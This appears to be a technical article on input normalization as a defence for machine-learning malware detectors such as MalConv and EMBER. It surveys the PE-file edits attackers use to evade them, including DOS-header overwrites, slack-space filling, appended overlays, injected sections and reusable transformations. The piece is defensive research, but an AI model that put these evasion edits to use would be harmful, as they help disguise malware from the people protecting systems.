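# Input normalization against reusable malware transformations

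## Windows program files, static detectors and edits that work on any sample

Input normalization is a defence for software that uses machine learning to recognize malicious programs. A normalizer converts each file to a standard form, its normal form, before the detector examines it. Two files with the same normal form get the same verdict, so an attacker gains nothing from an edit that the normalizer undoes. The defence is useful for Windows program files because they have room for bytes that do not affect what the program does, but that detectors usually take into account. An attacker who finds a good way to fill that room can reuse it to disguise many malicious programs.

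Static detectors judge a file without running it, so they can stop a program before it starts. Running the program in an instrumented virtual machine would give more direct evidence, but Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that this takes a lot of computation and that some malware can detect the analysis and change its behaviour. Anderson and Roth (2018) note in *EMBER* that no static method can classify every possible program correctly. A learned detector therefore relies on regularities in its training files, and some of those regularities concern parts of the file that do nothing.

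### A PE file from start to end

Windows stores programs in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file holds headers, a section table, and sections of code and data. The Windows loader reads these parts in order and places the file in memory to run.

A Windows program file starts with the DOS header, 64 bytes left over from MS-DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. The DOS stub follows it, a tiny program that prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode." The two together are usually 128 bytes long, according to the OSDev Wiki, a reference site for people who write operating systems. Microsoft describes both as there for MS-DOS compatibility only. A modern loader needs only the letters MZ at the very start and a four-byte number that gives the position of the next header. If either is wrong, Windows will not run the program, but the other bytes can hold anything. The next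 header can start almost anywhere because the loader uses that number to find it.

That next header is the PE header, which records the type of processor, the number of sections and similar facts. The optional header comes after it and, despite its name, is required in programs. It gives the address of the first instruction, the total size of the headers, and the file alignment (each section's position in the file must be a multiple of this number). It also contains the data directories, a list of pointers to tables elsewhere in the file, such as the import table, which names the functions that the program borrows from Windows libraries. The loader depends on most of these fields, but not all. The linker's version number, for instance, only records how somebody built the program.

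Each section has an entry in the section table that gives its name, its position and size on disk, its address in memory, and whether the program may write to it or execute it. By convention, code goes into a section named .text, data into .data or .rdata, and icons and other resources into .rsrc. Anderson and Roth note that these names are arbitrary to the loader.

A section's contents rarely fill its space on disk. Microsoft requires a section's size on disk to be a multiple of the file alignment, so the compiler pads the rest, normally with zeros. In an example file from Anderson and Roth, the .text section holds 3,270 bytes of code but takes up 3,584 bytes on disk. The other 314 bytes are slack space, which is unused filler inside or between sections. Anything after the last section is the overlay, which the loader does not place in memory. Some legitimate programs, especially installers,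 store data there and read it from disk themselves.

### How MalConv and EMBER turn a file into a score

MalConv, the neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced, takes the raw bytes of a file and no information about the format. It accepts about two million of them. Longer files lose their tail, as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) explains, and shorter ones get a special padding symbol up to the fixed length. The first layer replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, because byte values are more like letters than quantities: 65 is no nearer in meaning to 66 than to 200. The network then cuts the sequence into windows of 500 bytes, and 128 learned filters respond more or less strongly to each window. For each filter k, only the strongest response anywhere in the file survives:

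m_k = max over all windows i of a_k(i)

where a_k(i) is the response of filter k to window i. The last layers turn these 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malicious. In the version that *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes, a probability of 0.5 or more counts as malware.

Raff and colleagues had good reasons to keep only the maximum. The headers of a PE file point to everything else, so its contents can appear in almost any order, and a piece of malicious code may occur just once in an otherwise harmless file, where averaging would dilute its effect. But as long as the original windows stay aligned, extra bytes anywhere in the file can only raise m_k or leave it unchanged. Additions therefore lower the score by activating other filters, not by hiding the malicious code.

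MalConv2, a successor to the raw-byte detector MalConv, accepts files of up to 16 MB, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024). *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces the development of raw-byte detectors from convolutional networks like MalConv to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

EMBER's features are based on knowledge of the PE format. Anderson and Roth published the features of 1.1 million PE files, along with code that computes them and a model that uses them. The code describes a file with 2,351 numbers in eight groups. Five groups require parsing the file: general information such as file size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and section properties. The other three are a histogram of byte values, a second histogram that pairs byte values with the randomness of the bytes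 around them, and statistics about readable strings. Since functions can have any name, a hash function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots, 256 for libraries and 1,024 for functions. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) notes that version 2 of the feature set added the data directories. This version has 2,381 features, more than half of which describe imports.

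EMBER's model consists of 100 decision trees. Each tree makes a few comparisons, such as whether the file exceeds a certain size, and outputs a number. The model combines these numbers into a score. EMBER is old but still used as a benchmark. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, uses a classifier trained on its 2018 data. The newer standard, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), expands the description of each file to 2,568 features, including every field of the DOS header and 88 features for errors and warnings that occur when a program parses the file. A strange DOS header may reveal tampering, but including its fields also gives the model direct input from bytes that the loader skips.

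### Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold makes it catch more malware but also flag more harmless files. Researchers therefore set the threshold so that it flags a stated share of harmless files (the false-positive rate), then report the share of malware caught at that threshold (the detection rate).

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the tester sets the threshold so that exactly 100 harmless files score above it. If 940 malicious files also score above it, the detection rate is 94% at a 1% false-positive rate. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the tester has to raise the threshold until only 10 harmless files score above it. If 850 malicious files still do, the same detector's detection rate is 85%. The stricter figure matters in practice because an operator who scans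 a million harmless files a day would get 10,000 false alarms at the first setting and 1,000 at the second.

In Anderson and Roth's tests, EMBER's decision trees detected 98.2% of malware at a 1% false positive rate and 92.99% at 0.1%. A MalConv model that they trained on the same files detected 97.3% and 92.2%. They call their data relatively easy because they labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it. Joyce and colleagues trained a model that detected 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate on recent files in six formats.

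### Why an edit that changes no behaviour can change the verdict

Both detectors classify a program by comparing its file with the files in their training data, not by determining what the program does. Any feature that distinguished malware from harmless software in that data can therefore affect the classification.

*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) examines which bytes MalConv relies on. It applies integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs, to a version of MalConv that accepts one megabyte. The method needs a baseline x′ that carries no information. The paper uses an empty file, because the network gave a file full of zeros a 20% chance of being malware. The method moves in small steps along a straight line from x′ to the real file x, and at each step it computes how sensitive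 the score f is to each input. An input's share is its total change from x′ to x times the average of these sensitivities, and the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The code section had a large share of the weight, and the PE and optional headers had a larger one. Even the DOS header had some influence, with some of its bytes counting towards malware and others towards harmless software. The researchers then changed only DOS header bytes that the loader skips in 60 malicious files, and MalConv classified 52 of the files as benign. The sample is small, and the researchers had full access to the network and chose the bytes for each file separately, so the result shows how far the header can sway this one model, not how well an outsider would do. They add that the trick would not fool a human expert, who could replace the DOS header with a normal one, which is a simple form of input normalization.

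Raff and colleagues had earlier found a milder version of this. In 224 files, between 58% and 61% of the regions that MalConv picked out lay in the PE header. They considered this progress, because an older method based on short byte sequences had drawn almost all its information from the header. Headers are the most regular part of a program, so it is unsurprising that a trained model relies on them. Demetrio and colleagues suspect that MalConv learned a chance correlation between the malware label and the appearance of the header, which would no longer hold once somebody edits the header.

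EMBER's trees are exposed by another route, and the arithmetic is simple. Take a file of n bytes in which the byte value v makes up a share h(v), and append m bytes in which it makes up a share g(v). The entry for v in the histogram becomes

(n · h(v) + m · g(v)) / (n + m)

An addition as long as the file determines half of the histogram, while 3 KB in a 300 KB file accounts for about 1% of it and leaves the import features unchanged. Small edits should therefore affect the trees much less than they affect MalConv, though large ones might still evade the trees.

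### The free regions and the edits that use them

A free region is any part of a file that an attacker can fill or change without altering what the program does. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) collected the published edits to such regions and added new ones, including extending the DOS header and shifting a section.

| Free region | What the edit does | Why the program still runs | What changes for the detector |
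|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | Overwrites the bytes that the loader skips | The MZ mark and the pointer to the PE header stay intact | The first bytes that MalConv takes in; the DOS header features in EMBER version 3 |
| Other header fields | Changes section names and similar entries | The loader attaches no meaning to them | Header bytes; EMBER's section features |
| Extended DOS header | Moves the PE header further into the file and fills the gap | The loader follows the pointer to the new position | The position of everything that follows; file size and histograms |
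| Shifted sections | Opens a gap before the first section and fills it | The section table gives the new positions | The position of code and data; file size and histograms |
| Slack space | Replaces the filler | The program makes no use of it | Windows that used to hold zeros; histograms |
| Overlay | Appends bytes to the end | The loader does not place them in memory | File size, histograms, strings; MalConv only if they fall within its input limit |
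| New sections (section injection) | Adds a section and its entry in the section table | The loader places it in memory, but the program does not need it | All of the above, plus the names and sizes of sections |

The survey also covers edits that do not fill a region, such as adding imports or replacing instructions with equivalent ones. The attacker cannot choose the bytes of these edits freely, because an import entry must follow a set format and the new instructions must do the same work as the old ones.

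In 2020, Demetrio and colleagues tested the byte-level edits on 104 malicious files, with every detection threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their targets were MalConv, EMBER's trees, and a deeper network that takes only the first 100 KB of a file and, unlike MalConv, uses the position of patterns in the file. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could substantially lower detection by extending the header or shifting a section, though shifting was less effective against MalConv. For the deeper network, the edits averaged about 2% of its input, or roughly 3 KB. Appending bytes worked well against MalConv but poorly against the deeper network, whose input often ended before the appended bytes began.

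None of the files that the researchers had prepared against the networks evaded the trees, as expected from the arithmetic. The attack did evade the trees when it added more material copied from harmless programs and adjusted it by querying the trees repeatedly. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, adding new sections filled with such material had reduced the trees' detection rate to below 20%.

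These numbers have limitations, since a third of the 104 files also appear in EMBER's data, and the researchers checked the edits in a Windows virtual machine during development but didn't run every edited file afterwards. The results also can't be compared directly with the 52 out of 60 from 2019, because the thresholds differ. MalConv's threshold was 0.99 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a file whose score drops from 0.999 to 0.95 evades detection, but it would still be detected at a threshold of 0.5.

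### Reusable transformations

Most of the edits in the survey are only partly reusable. The attacker changes the same region in every file but works out new bytes for each one, and the query-based experiments allowed 3,000 queries per file. A reusable transformation, or universal attack, is one edit, or a fixed sequence of edits, that evades a detector on many different malware samples. If f(z) is the score of a file z, θ is the alarm threshold, and h is the edit, a tailored edit needs f(h(z)) < θ for a single z, while a reusable one needs it, with the same h, for a large share of the malware that the detector would otherwise catch. That share measures how reusable the edit is. Packers, which compress or encrypt a program and restore it when it runs, can act as reusable transformations, and experiments on universal perturbations search for single byte patterns that evade the detector on many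 samples.

Reusable edits should worry defenders because they save attackers work. Malware authors release new builds all the time, and a tailored edit has to be redone for each one, with every query to a live detector risking attention. A reusable edit can be added to the build process once, after which new files come out already disguised, and the person using it does not need to know anything about machine learning. It also does more damage. A tailored edit hides a single file, which an ordinary signature (a rule that matches known malware) will catch as soon as somebody reports it. A reusable edit lowers the detection rate for many malware families at once, including those no analyst has seen yet, and catching unseen malware is the main reason to use a learned detector.

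A defender can write a rule against a byte pattern that appears unchanged in thousands of files, but the attacker can then put a new pattern in the same region, so such rules don't work for long. An edit that has to work on nearly any file can only use regions that nearly every file has, such as the DOS header, which the loader mostly skips, the filler at the ends of sections, and the end of the file, where bytes can be appended. These regions are few and follow from a published format, so a defender can address each one without knowing which bytes the next attacker will put there.

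## Deciding which edits a normalizer can cancel

Some edits to PE files are easy to undo. A normalizer can write the same standard DOS stub into every file without losing anything that matters to a program. Other edits leave a file that resembles an ordinary program with one more section or a few more imports. Removing such sections and imports from every file would also remove differences that separate malicious programs from harmless ones. A defender therefore has to decide which edits to cancel before building a normalizer. The same problem came up earlier in network monitoring and virus scanning.

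### Earlier normalizers for network traffic and program code

A network intrusion detection system monitors the packets on a network link for attacks. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) explain how attackers can evade it by exploiting differences in how operating systems handle odd packets. If two fragments of a message overlap and contain different data, some systems keep the data that arrived first, while others choose by the position of the fragments. An attacker can put harmless text in one fragment and the attack in the other, and the monitor can't reliably predict which text the target will assemble. Packets also carry a time-to-live value that limits how many routers they can pass through. If the attacker sets it low enough, a packet gets past the monitor but expires before it reaches the target.

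Their solution was a traffic normalizer, which sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it so that only one interpretation remains. If a sender repeats data with different content, for example, the normalizer can replace the later copy with the first. It can also raise low time-to-live values to a fixed minimum. Other researchers came up with the same idea at about the same time and called it a protocol scrubber.

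To find the ambiguities, Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field. For each field they considered which values it could take, how an attacker could use them, what a normalizer could do about it, and which legitimate uses that would break. They identified 73 normalizations and implemented 54. Many of these address evasions they considered very unlikely, but they included them because limiting what an attacker can vary also stops attacks that nobody has thought of.

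Some of the normalizations had side effects. Raising time-to-live values, for example, breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring along the way. Some ambiguities could not be removed at all. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, lets a sender mark a character as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving application gets either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. Handley and colleagues could not write a correct rule for this case because the packets contain no information about those settings.

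A traffic normalizer has to deliver its output to the recipient, but a file normalizer can work on a copy, pass it to the detector and discard it, while Windows runs the original file. The normalized copy therefore doesn't need to run, as long as it preserves what the detector needs.

Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues (2005), in *Malware Normalization*, applied the idea to malicious programs, with the traffic normalizer as their explicit model. Their normalizer takes a disguised program and returns a cleaned one, which any existing virus scanner can then examine. It undoes code reordering, junk insertion and packing:

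- Code reordering shuffles the instructions in the file and connects them with jumps, so that they still run in the original order. The normalizer looks for instructions that the program reaches only through unconditional jumps. One of these jumps must be superfluous, so the normalizer puts the target instructions in its place, and repeats this until it finds no more of them.
- Junk insertion adds instructions that have no effect. The normalizer passes each self-contained piece of code to an automatic prover, which checks whether the piece leaves all registers and memory as they were. If it does, the normalizer deletes it.
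- For packed programs, the normalizer runs the file in an emulator and records everything the program writes to memory. It stops when the program is about to execute something that it wrote earlier, and saves the restored code as a new file.

The researchers disguised known viruses with these methods and ran four virus scanners on them before and after normalization. They made 3,000 variants of the Beagle.Y virus by reordering, and used seven packers to make 90 variants of Beagle and Netsky viruses. The table gives both sets of detection rates, rounded to whole percentages. The rows for reordering and junk cover variants in which the researchers altered half of the program.

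| Disguise | Norton | McAfee | Sophos | ClamAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered code | 100 → 100 | 51 → 100 | 5 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Inserted junk | 100 → 100 | 44 → 100 | 27 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Packing | 60 → 76 | 58 → 94 | 59 → 83 | 29 → 82 |

Norton and ClamAV still detected Beagle.Y after reordering and junk insertion because their signatures match the virus's data, which these changes don't affect. Detection was less consistent for packed viruses, even after unpacking. Some signatures depend on the address of the first instruction, which was sometimes different in the unpacked file. When the researchers corrected the address by hand, the scanners identified the viruses reliably. ClamAV also lacked signatures for the unpacked versions of some viruses. In both cases the normalizer had recovered the malicious code, but in a form that the scanner did not recognize. A learned detector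 would have the same problem if its developers trained it on raw files and then gave it normalized ones.

The tests cover a few virus families and disguises that the researchers applied themselves. They include no harmless programs, so they don't measure how many false alarms normalization might cause. The prototype was also slow. Unpacking and undoing reordered code took 10 to 15 seconds each, and removing junk code took much longer. After the first two steps, someone also had to help reassemble the program by hand.

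### An attacker who can combine edits freely

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, developed a theory of when normalization helps a learned classifier. They describe the attacker by a relation R, which is a set of pairs of inputs. The pair (x, z) is in R if a single permitted edit turns x into z, written x → z. Attackers can repeat and combine edits as often as they like, so x →* z means that some number of edits, possibly none, leads from x to z. Given a file x, the attacker can submit any file in the set

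T(x) = { z : x →* z }

Most research on adversarial examples limits the attacker to small changes, such as slight adjustments to an image's pixels. T(x) has no such limit, which suits malware, because an author can append any number of bytes as long as the program still works. A reusable transformation is then a fixed sequence of edits in R that the attacker can apply to almost any file. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence, and that both sides know R. The assumption about R needs the most scrutiny, because the theory offers no protection against edits the defender failed to list.

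A classifier f is robust at x if f(z) = f(x) for every z in T(x). To be robust at every file, it has to satisfy one condition:

x → z implies f(x) = f(z), for all x and z

If no single edit changes the verdict, a chain of edits can't change it either. A defender can therefore examine the edits one at a time instead of examining every combination. Robust accuracy is the share of files that f labels correctly and at which f is robust.

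Wang and colleagues' normalize-and-predict method uses a normalizer N to convert every file to its normal form, both in training and in use, so the verdict on x is f(N(x)). If all the files in T(x) have the same normal form, the verdict is robust at x, regardless of how well f was trained. A defender can test this property without a detector by editing a file, normalizing both versions, and comparing the results byte by byte. Handley and colleagues ran a related check on their traffic normalizer by passing its output through it a second time, which should change nothing.

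Robustness alone is easy to achieve. A normalizer that returns the same empty file for every input makes any classifier perfectly robust, but the classifier can no longer distinguish malware from benign files. A good normalizer has to return the same output for all files that an attacker can exchange for one another, and merge as few other files as possible.

### Equivalence groups and the cost of merging files

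Two files belong to the same equivalence group if permitted edits can turn each into the other. A file with no such partner forms its own group. Wang and colleagues define a normalizer by equivalence group as one that returns one fixed member of a group for every file in that group.

Their main theorem covers all possible labelling functions, meaning every way of assigning verdicts to files. At least one function with the highest possible robust accuracy gives all members of each group the same verdict, and a classifier that receives only the normal forms can reproduce it exactly. Normalizing within groups therefore doesn't lower the best achievable robust accuracy.

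For the proof, suppose that a classifier f has the best robust accuracy but gives different verdicts on x and z, which are in the same group. Changing the verdict on z to match the one on x cannot lower robust accuracy at any file y. If the attacker can reach neither x nor z from y, the change has no effect there. If the attacker can reach one of them, they can also reach the other, because edits lead from x to z and back. In that case f already gave two different verdicts within T(y), so it was not robust at y to begin with. The same change works on any other such pair.

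This definition treats every file as open to attack, though developers of harmless software have no reason to disguise it. The argument still holds if only malware authors make edits. When a detector flags one member of a group and passes another, an informed attacker submits the one that passes. The detector then catches none of that malware but still raises false alarms on harmless files that look like the flagged version.

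How much the merging lowers accuracy on unaltered files depends on what R connects. No accuracy is lost when x and z would usually have the same label. For example, two copies of a program that differ only in their DOS stubs are equally malicious, so a detector can treat them alike without losing accuracy.

Merging two versions lowers accuracy when attackers can turn each into the other but the versions tend to have different labels. Wang and colleagues give the example of two library functions that do the same job, one freely available and one that requires authentication. Most malware authors use the free one for convenience, so its use is a strong sign of malware. Suppose 80 malicious and 20 harmless programs use the free function, and 10 malicious and 90 harmless programs use the protected one. A detector that flags the free function is right about 170 of the 200 programs. Once malware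 authors get past the authentication and switch, it catches no malware, still flags 20 harmless programs, and is right about only 90. If the two functions are merged and the detector has no other information, it does best to pass every program, and it is right about 110 whether or not anyone attacks. Merging therefore gives 60 fewer correct verdicts before the malware authors switch and 20 more afterwards.

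The worst case is a file x that the attacker can turn into z₁ or z₂, which have different labels and can't be turned into each other. Robustness at x would require the same verdict on z₁ and z₂, so here it conflicts even with robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues mention code injection, where an abstract function can become two concrete functions with different purposes. A defender can also create this situation by mistake. If they declare all appended data irrelevant, two installers with the same program code but different payloads after the last section get the same normal form, even if one payload is a game and the other a virus.

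The theorem covers all classifiers, but a real detector belongs to a limited family of models and learns from a limited number of files. Normalization can help such a detector, as Wang and colleagues show with a small example. Each file has five yes-or-no features, a, a′, b, c and d, where a and a′ stand for interchangeable functions. A file is malicious if it has b and c, or b and at least one of a and a′, or c and d and at least one of a and a′. No weighted sum of the five features classifies every file correctly, because the sum counts the same ability twice when a file has both a and a′. If a normalizer merges a and a′ into one feature, weights of 0.4 for the merged feature, 0.7 for b, 0.5 for c and 0.2 for d classify every file correctly with a threshold of 1.

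### Reversible and one-way edits

When every edit in R has an inverse in R, the set T(x) is the equivalence group of x. Normalizing by equivalence group then cancels the edits exactly, because it makes the verdict robust for every file and merges only files that the attacker could already turn into one another. Overwriting the DOS stub is reversible because anyone who can write new bytes there can also restore the old ones. Extending the DOS header is also reversible because a second edit can move the PE header back.

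An attacker can add almost any Windows function to a program's import list because the program never has to call it. A normalizer can safely delete an entry only if the program doesn't need it, and the list doesn't record which entries the program needs. For example, a text editor might import functions for opening and saving files, while ransomware imports the same functions plus one for encryption. The longer list could also belong to the text editor with an unneeded entry added. A normalizer that deleted the encryption function would give the text editor and the ransomware the same import list.

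An attacker can turn an empty import list into any other list by adding entries, so a detector that is robust to arbitrary additions at every file must give every list the same verdict as the empty one. Defenders therefore have to settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that of monotonic models, whose score can only rise when something is added.

Wang and colleagues normalize the reversible edits and handle the one-way edits with adversarial training, which searches for edits that mislead the current model and then trains the model on the edited files. Normalizing first makes this search much smaller. If a program uses n functions and each has k interchangeable versions, substitution alone produces kⁿ variants. For 20 functions with 3 versions each, that is about 3.5 billion variants, which normalization reduces to one.

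Whether an edit is one-way also depends on what information the normalizer has. A list of imports doesn't show which ones the program uses, but the program's code sometimes does. The same edit, such as adding unused imports, can therefore be irreversible for a detector that receives only function names but reversible for a normalizer that analyses the code.

### One file in four versions

Suppose a 200 KB malicious program doesn't read its own overlay, and a defender has a simple normalizer that deletes the overlay and replaces the DOS header and stub with standard ones. An attacker prepares three more versions of the program. Version B has 50 KB of text from a harmless program appended to it. Version C has different bytes in the DOS stub. Version D has the same text as version B, but in a new section with its own entry in the section table.

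| Version | Edit | What the normalizer does | Normal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Writes the standard DOS header and stub | P |
| B | 50 KB appended | Deletes the overlay, writes the standard DOS header and stub | P |
| C | Different DOS stub | Writes the standard DOS header and stub | P |
| D | 50 KB in a new section | Writes the standard DOS header and stub, keeps the section | Q |

Versions A, B and C become identical, so any detector gives them the same score. Version D has a different normal form because the loader places the new section in memory, and it isn't clear from the headers whether the program uses it. If the normalizer deleted every section that seemed unusual, it would also remove data that some harmless programs need, and an attacker could avoid the rule by giving the section an ordinary name and size.

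The normalizer is still useful against an attacker who adds a section. If they also append text to version D and change its DOS stub, the file still has the normal form Q. The normalizer reduces a reusable transformation that combines all three edits to the added section alone, and whether that section is enough to evade detection depends on the detector. The example also assumes that the program doesn't read its overlay. If it does, version B might behave differently from version A, and the two files should not share a normal form.

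### Recognizing programmers by their code

Finding the chosen member of an equivalence group can require a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues used an approximation. They gave each program a number, such as a count of certain features in its code, and their normalizer applies edits that lower this number until no available edit lowers it further. Each step lowers the number by at least one, so the process must end. Every edit the normalizer uses has an inverse, so the result stays in the program's group. But two members of a group could end at different results and so not share a normal form.

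They first tested this on identifying who wrote a piece of code, a task outside malware detection. Their data was 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers who had solved the same eight problems in a programming competition. They tested on each problem in turn after training on the other seven. The attack, taken from earlier work by other researchers, searches for a sequence of edits that misleads the classifier. It uses 42 kinds of edit, such as replacing one type of loop with another.

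The normalizer covers 35 of the 42 edits. One of the seven left out copies a function's body into the place that calls it, which can break larger projects where other files use the function. The other six rename functions and variables to match another programmer's habits. Names are good evidence of who wrote a program, so normalizing them would have discarded much of what the classifier needs.

The researchers tested two kinds of classifier, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and an LSTM (a neural network that processes code as a sequence). The table gives the percentage of files assigned to the right programmer.

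| Attack | LSTM, normalized | LSTM, adversarially trained | LSTM, no defence | Forest, normalized | Forest, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 76.7 | 88.4 | 76.1 | 90.4 |
| 35 edits, attacker ignores the normalizer | 73.7 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 72.3 | 13.2 |
| 35 edits, attacker plans around the normalizer | 71.2 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 70.5 | 13.2 |
| All 42 edits, attacker plans around the normalizer | 49.9 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 37.3 | 1.0 |

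Normalization lowered the LSTM's accuracy on unaltered files by almost 10 points but raised its accuracy under attack by 50 points. An exact normalizer would have kept accuracy at 78.7% against the 35 edits it covers. Accuracy instead fell to 71.2%, which suggests that some versions of the same program ended up with different normal forms, as one might expect from an approximate normalizer.

Accuracy fell to 49.9% once the attacker could use the seven edits the normalizer did not cover, and Wang and colleagues report that the attack used those edits most of the time. Closing most of the free regions in a PE file makes attacks harder, but it also pushes attackers towards the regions that are still open. A good result on the covered edits is therefore weak evidence of how well the normalizer will work against an attacker who can use others.

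Adversarial training did much worse. The LSTM trained this way scored about 60% against the weakened attack used in training, but only 30.8% against the full attack. The researchers had weakened the attack because the search was so slow, and training still took more than 20 days on a server with 72 processor cores, whereas normalization added less than 12 hours. The comparison therefore partly reflects computing power, and a defender with more of it might get better results from adversarial training. But attackers can also get more computing power, and the normalizer's protection does not depend on how thoroughly they search.

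### Detecting malware from imported functions

The malware experiment used a data set that records, as a list of ones and zeros, which of 22,761 library functions each Windows program uses. It did not use the program files. Wang and colleagues took 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless programs from the data set and trained a neural network on 60% of them, keeping 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

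The attacker could add functions, which changes features from zero to one, and could replace a function with an equivalent one. The researchers found equivalents through naming patterns. Windows often has the same function in several libraries, or in versions for different kinds of text, and marks some extended or more secure versions with a suffix. This gave them about 2,000 groups, the largest with 23 functions. Their normalizer replaces each group with a single feature that is one if the program uses any function in the group. Substituting one function for another in its group doesn't change that feature, and they use adversarial training to handle the additions.

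| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed under attack | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization and adversarial training | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |
| Adversarial training on additions and substitutions | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Adversarial training on additions only | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

The top two rows are the fairest comparison, because both detectors had defences against both kinds of edit and their false-positive rates were nearly equal. Normalizing the substitutions reduced the miss rate under attack from 27.9% to 5.5%. Most evasions of the detector that didn't normalize them came from an attack that searches each group of equivalent functions for the most misleading combination. The researchers had left this attack out of training because it takes too much computation. Such a search cannot help an attacker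 against the normalized detector. That detector's resistance to added functions is not guaranteed, however, and the 5.5% holds only for the three attack methods tested.

The experiment could not measure how weak a detector is to edits in the free regions of a PE file, or how well a normalizer removes them, because padding, a new DOS stub or altered slack space would leave the list of functions unchanged. The attacks also changed ones and zeros instead of programs, so nobody had to build a working file. A function's "secure" version often takes different arguments from the ordinary one, and a malware author would then have to change the code that calls it as well as the name in the import list.

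A false-positive rate near 12% is also far too high for an operator to tolerate. The normalized detector would raise about twelve times as many false alarms as a detector set to the usual 1%. The test set hides this problem because half of its programs were malicious. If one file in a thousand were malicious, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The experiment can't show how the four detectors would compare at 1% or 0.1%, since a stricter threshold would change all their miss rates. Some malware would score only just above the higher threshold before any attack, and a few added functions might push it below. The gap between 5.5% and 27.9% could therefore grow or shrink. Measuring it would require setting each detector's threshold at the stricter rate and running the attacks again.

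## Removing appended data, clearing gaps and rewriting headers

A normalizer for PE files can undo most of the reversible edits by cutting off the overlay, clearing the gaps, resetting parts of the headers and rebuilding the layout. The detector is then retrained on the normalized files.

### Cutting off the overlay

A section's position and size on disk, both listed in the section table, add up to the point where the section ends. The normalizer cuts everything after the last such point. Mertens (2024), in *Managing PE Files With Overlays*, applied this rule to a program that arrived in a 1.1 MB archive and unpacked to 750 MB. Its section table had three entries:

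| Section | Position on disk | Size on disk | Size in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| .text | 512 | 587,776 | 587,568 |
| .rsrc | 588,288 | 2,048 | 1,580 |
| .reloc | 590,336 | 512 | 12 |

The last section ends at 590,336 + 512 = 590,848. The remaining 749,409,152 bytes were overlay, mostly or entirely zeros, which is why the archive was so small. The program was XWorm, a well-known remote-control malware. Attackers inflate files like this because many security tools skip very large ones to save time. Cutting off the padding helps any detector because the file becomes small enough to scan, even though the padding wasn't aimed at a learned model.

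Mertens's short script takes the last entry in the section table as the last section. A normalizer should instead take the largest end position of any section:

E = max over all sections i of (position_i + size_i)

The section table lists sections by memory address, and their order on disk can differ. The last entry can also describe a section with no bytes on disk and a file offset of zero, in which case the script would treat the whole file as overlay.

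Removing appended data undoes this transformation whatever the data's length or content. It also keeps the data from changing the detector's summary features. David Elkind of the security company CrowdStrike points out that appended text changes EMBER's values for file size, overlay size and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes are).

Some programs need their overlay, however. Mertens warns that malware may keep its configuration or further code there, and installers and signed files have legitimate data after the last section. The Binary Refinery function documented in *Module refinery.units.formats.pe.pestrip* allows for some of this, as it removes the overlay but has separate options for certificates and data directories.

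The size of the overlay is also a clue. Quiring and colleagues won the defenders' part of a Microsoft contest in 2020 with a system called PEberus. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), one of PEberus's checks looks for an overlay that makes up an unusually large share of the file. A defender can run such a check on the original file and give the learned detector the normalized copy. More padding then only makes a file more suspicious, though the check may also flag harmless installers.

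### Clearing the gaps

For each section, the normalizer compares the size in memory with the size on disk and sets any surplus bytes on disk to zero. In Mertens's file, this affects 208 bytes in .text, 468 in .rsrc and 500 in .reloc, or 0.2% of the program. The normalizer also clears any space between the end of one section and the start of the next. It reads the section sizes from the section table, which the attack in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* also used to find free space.

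Overwriting gaps with zeros destroys little information, but it can remove a hint about how the program was built. Some compilers leave characteristic filler in these gaps, and in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) suggest that detectors may recognize these patterns.

This step depends on a number that the attacker can edit, the section's size in memory. If they raise it to match the section's size on disk, the normalizer treats the filler as content and keeps it. Malware in circulation already varies this number. In *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques*, Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues (2025) analysed reports on 4 million Windows files from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through about 70 antivirus engines. Among files with identical section contents, the sizes in memory varied widely. The researchers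 think malware authors do this to give each copy a different hash (a short fingerprint computed from the whole file), not to fool learned detectors. A normalizer could try to detect where the real content ends, but it would still miss filler that resembles data.

### Resetting header fields and removing debugging data

The normalizer replaces the DOS stub with a standard one and writes standard values into the 58 bytes of the DOS header that the loader skips. It also resets the build time, the linker version and the checksum, which Windows verifies only for drivers and some system libraries. It replaces section names with neutral labels. *Against All Odds* (2020), which describes PEberus, mentions the timestamp, the checksum and section names among the things that attackers can easily change. In a group of 10,295 spyware files with the same imports, Abuadbba and colleagues found that sections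 with identical contents had random-looking names.

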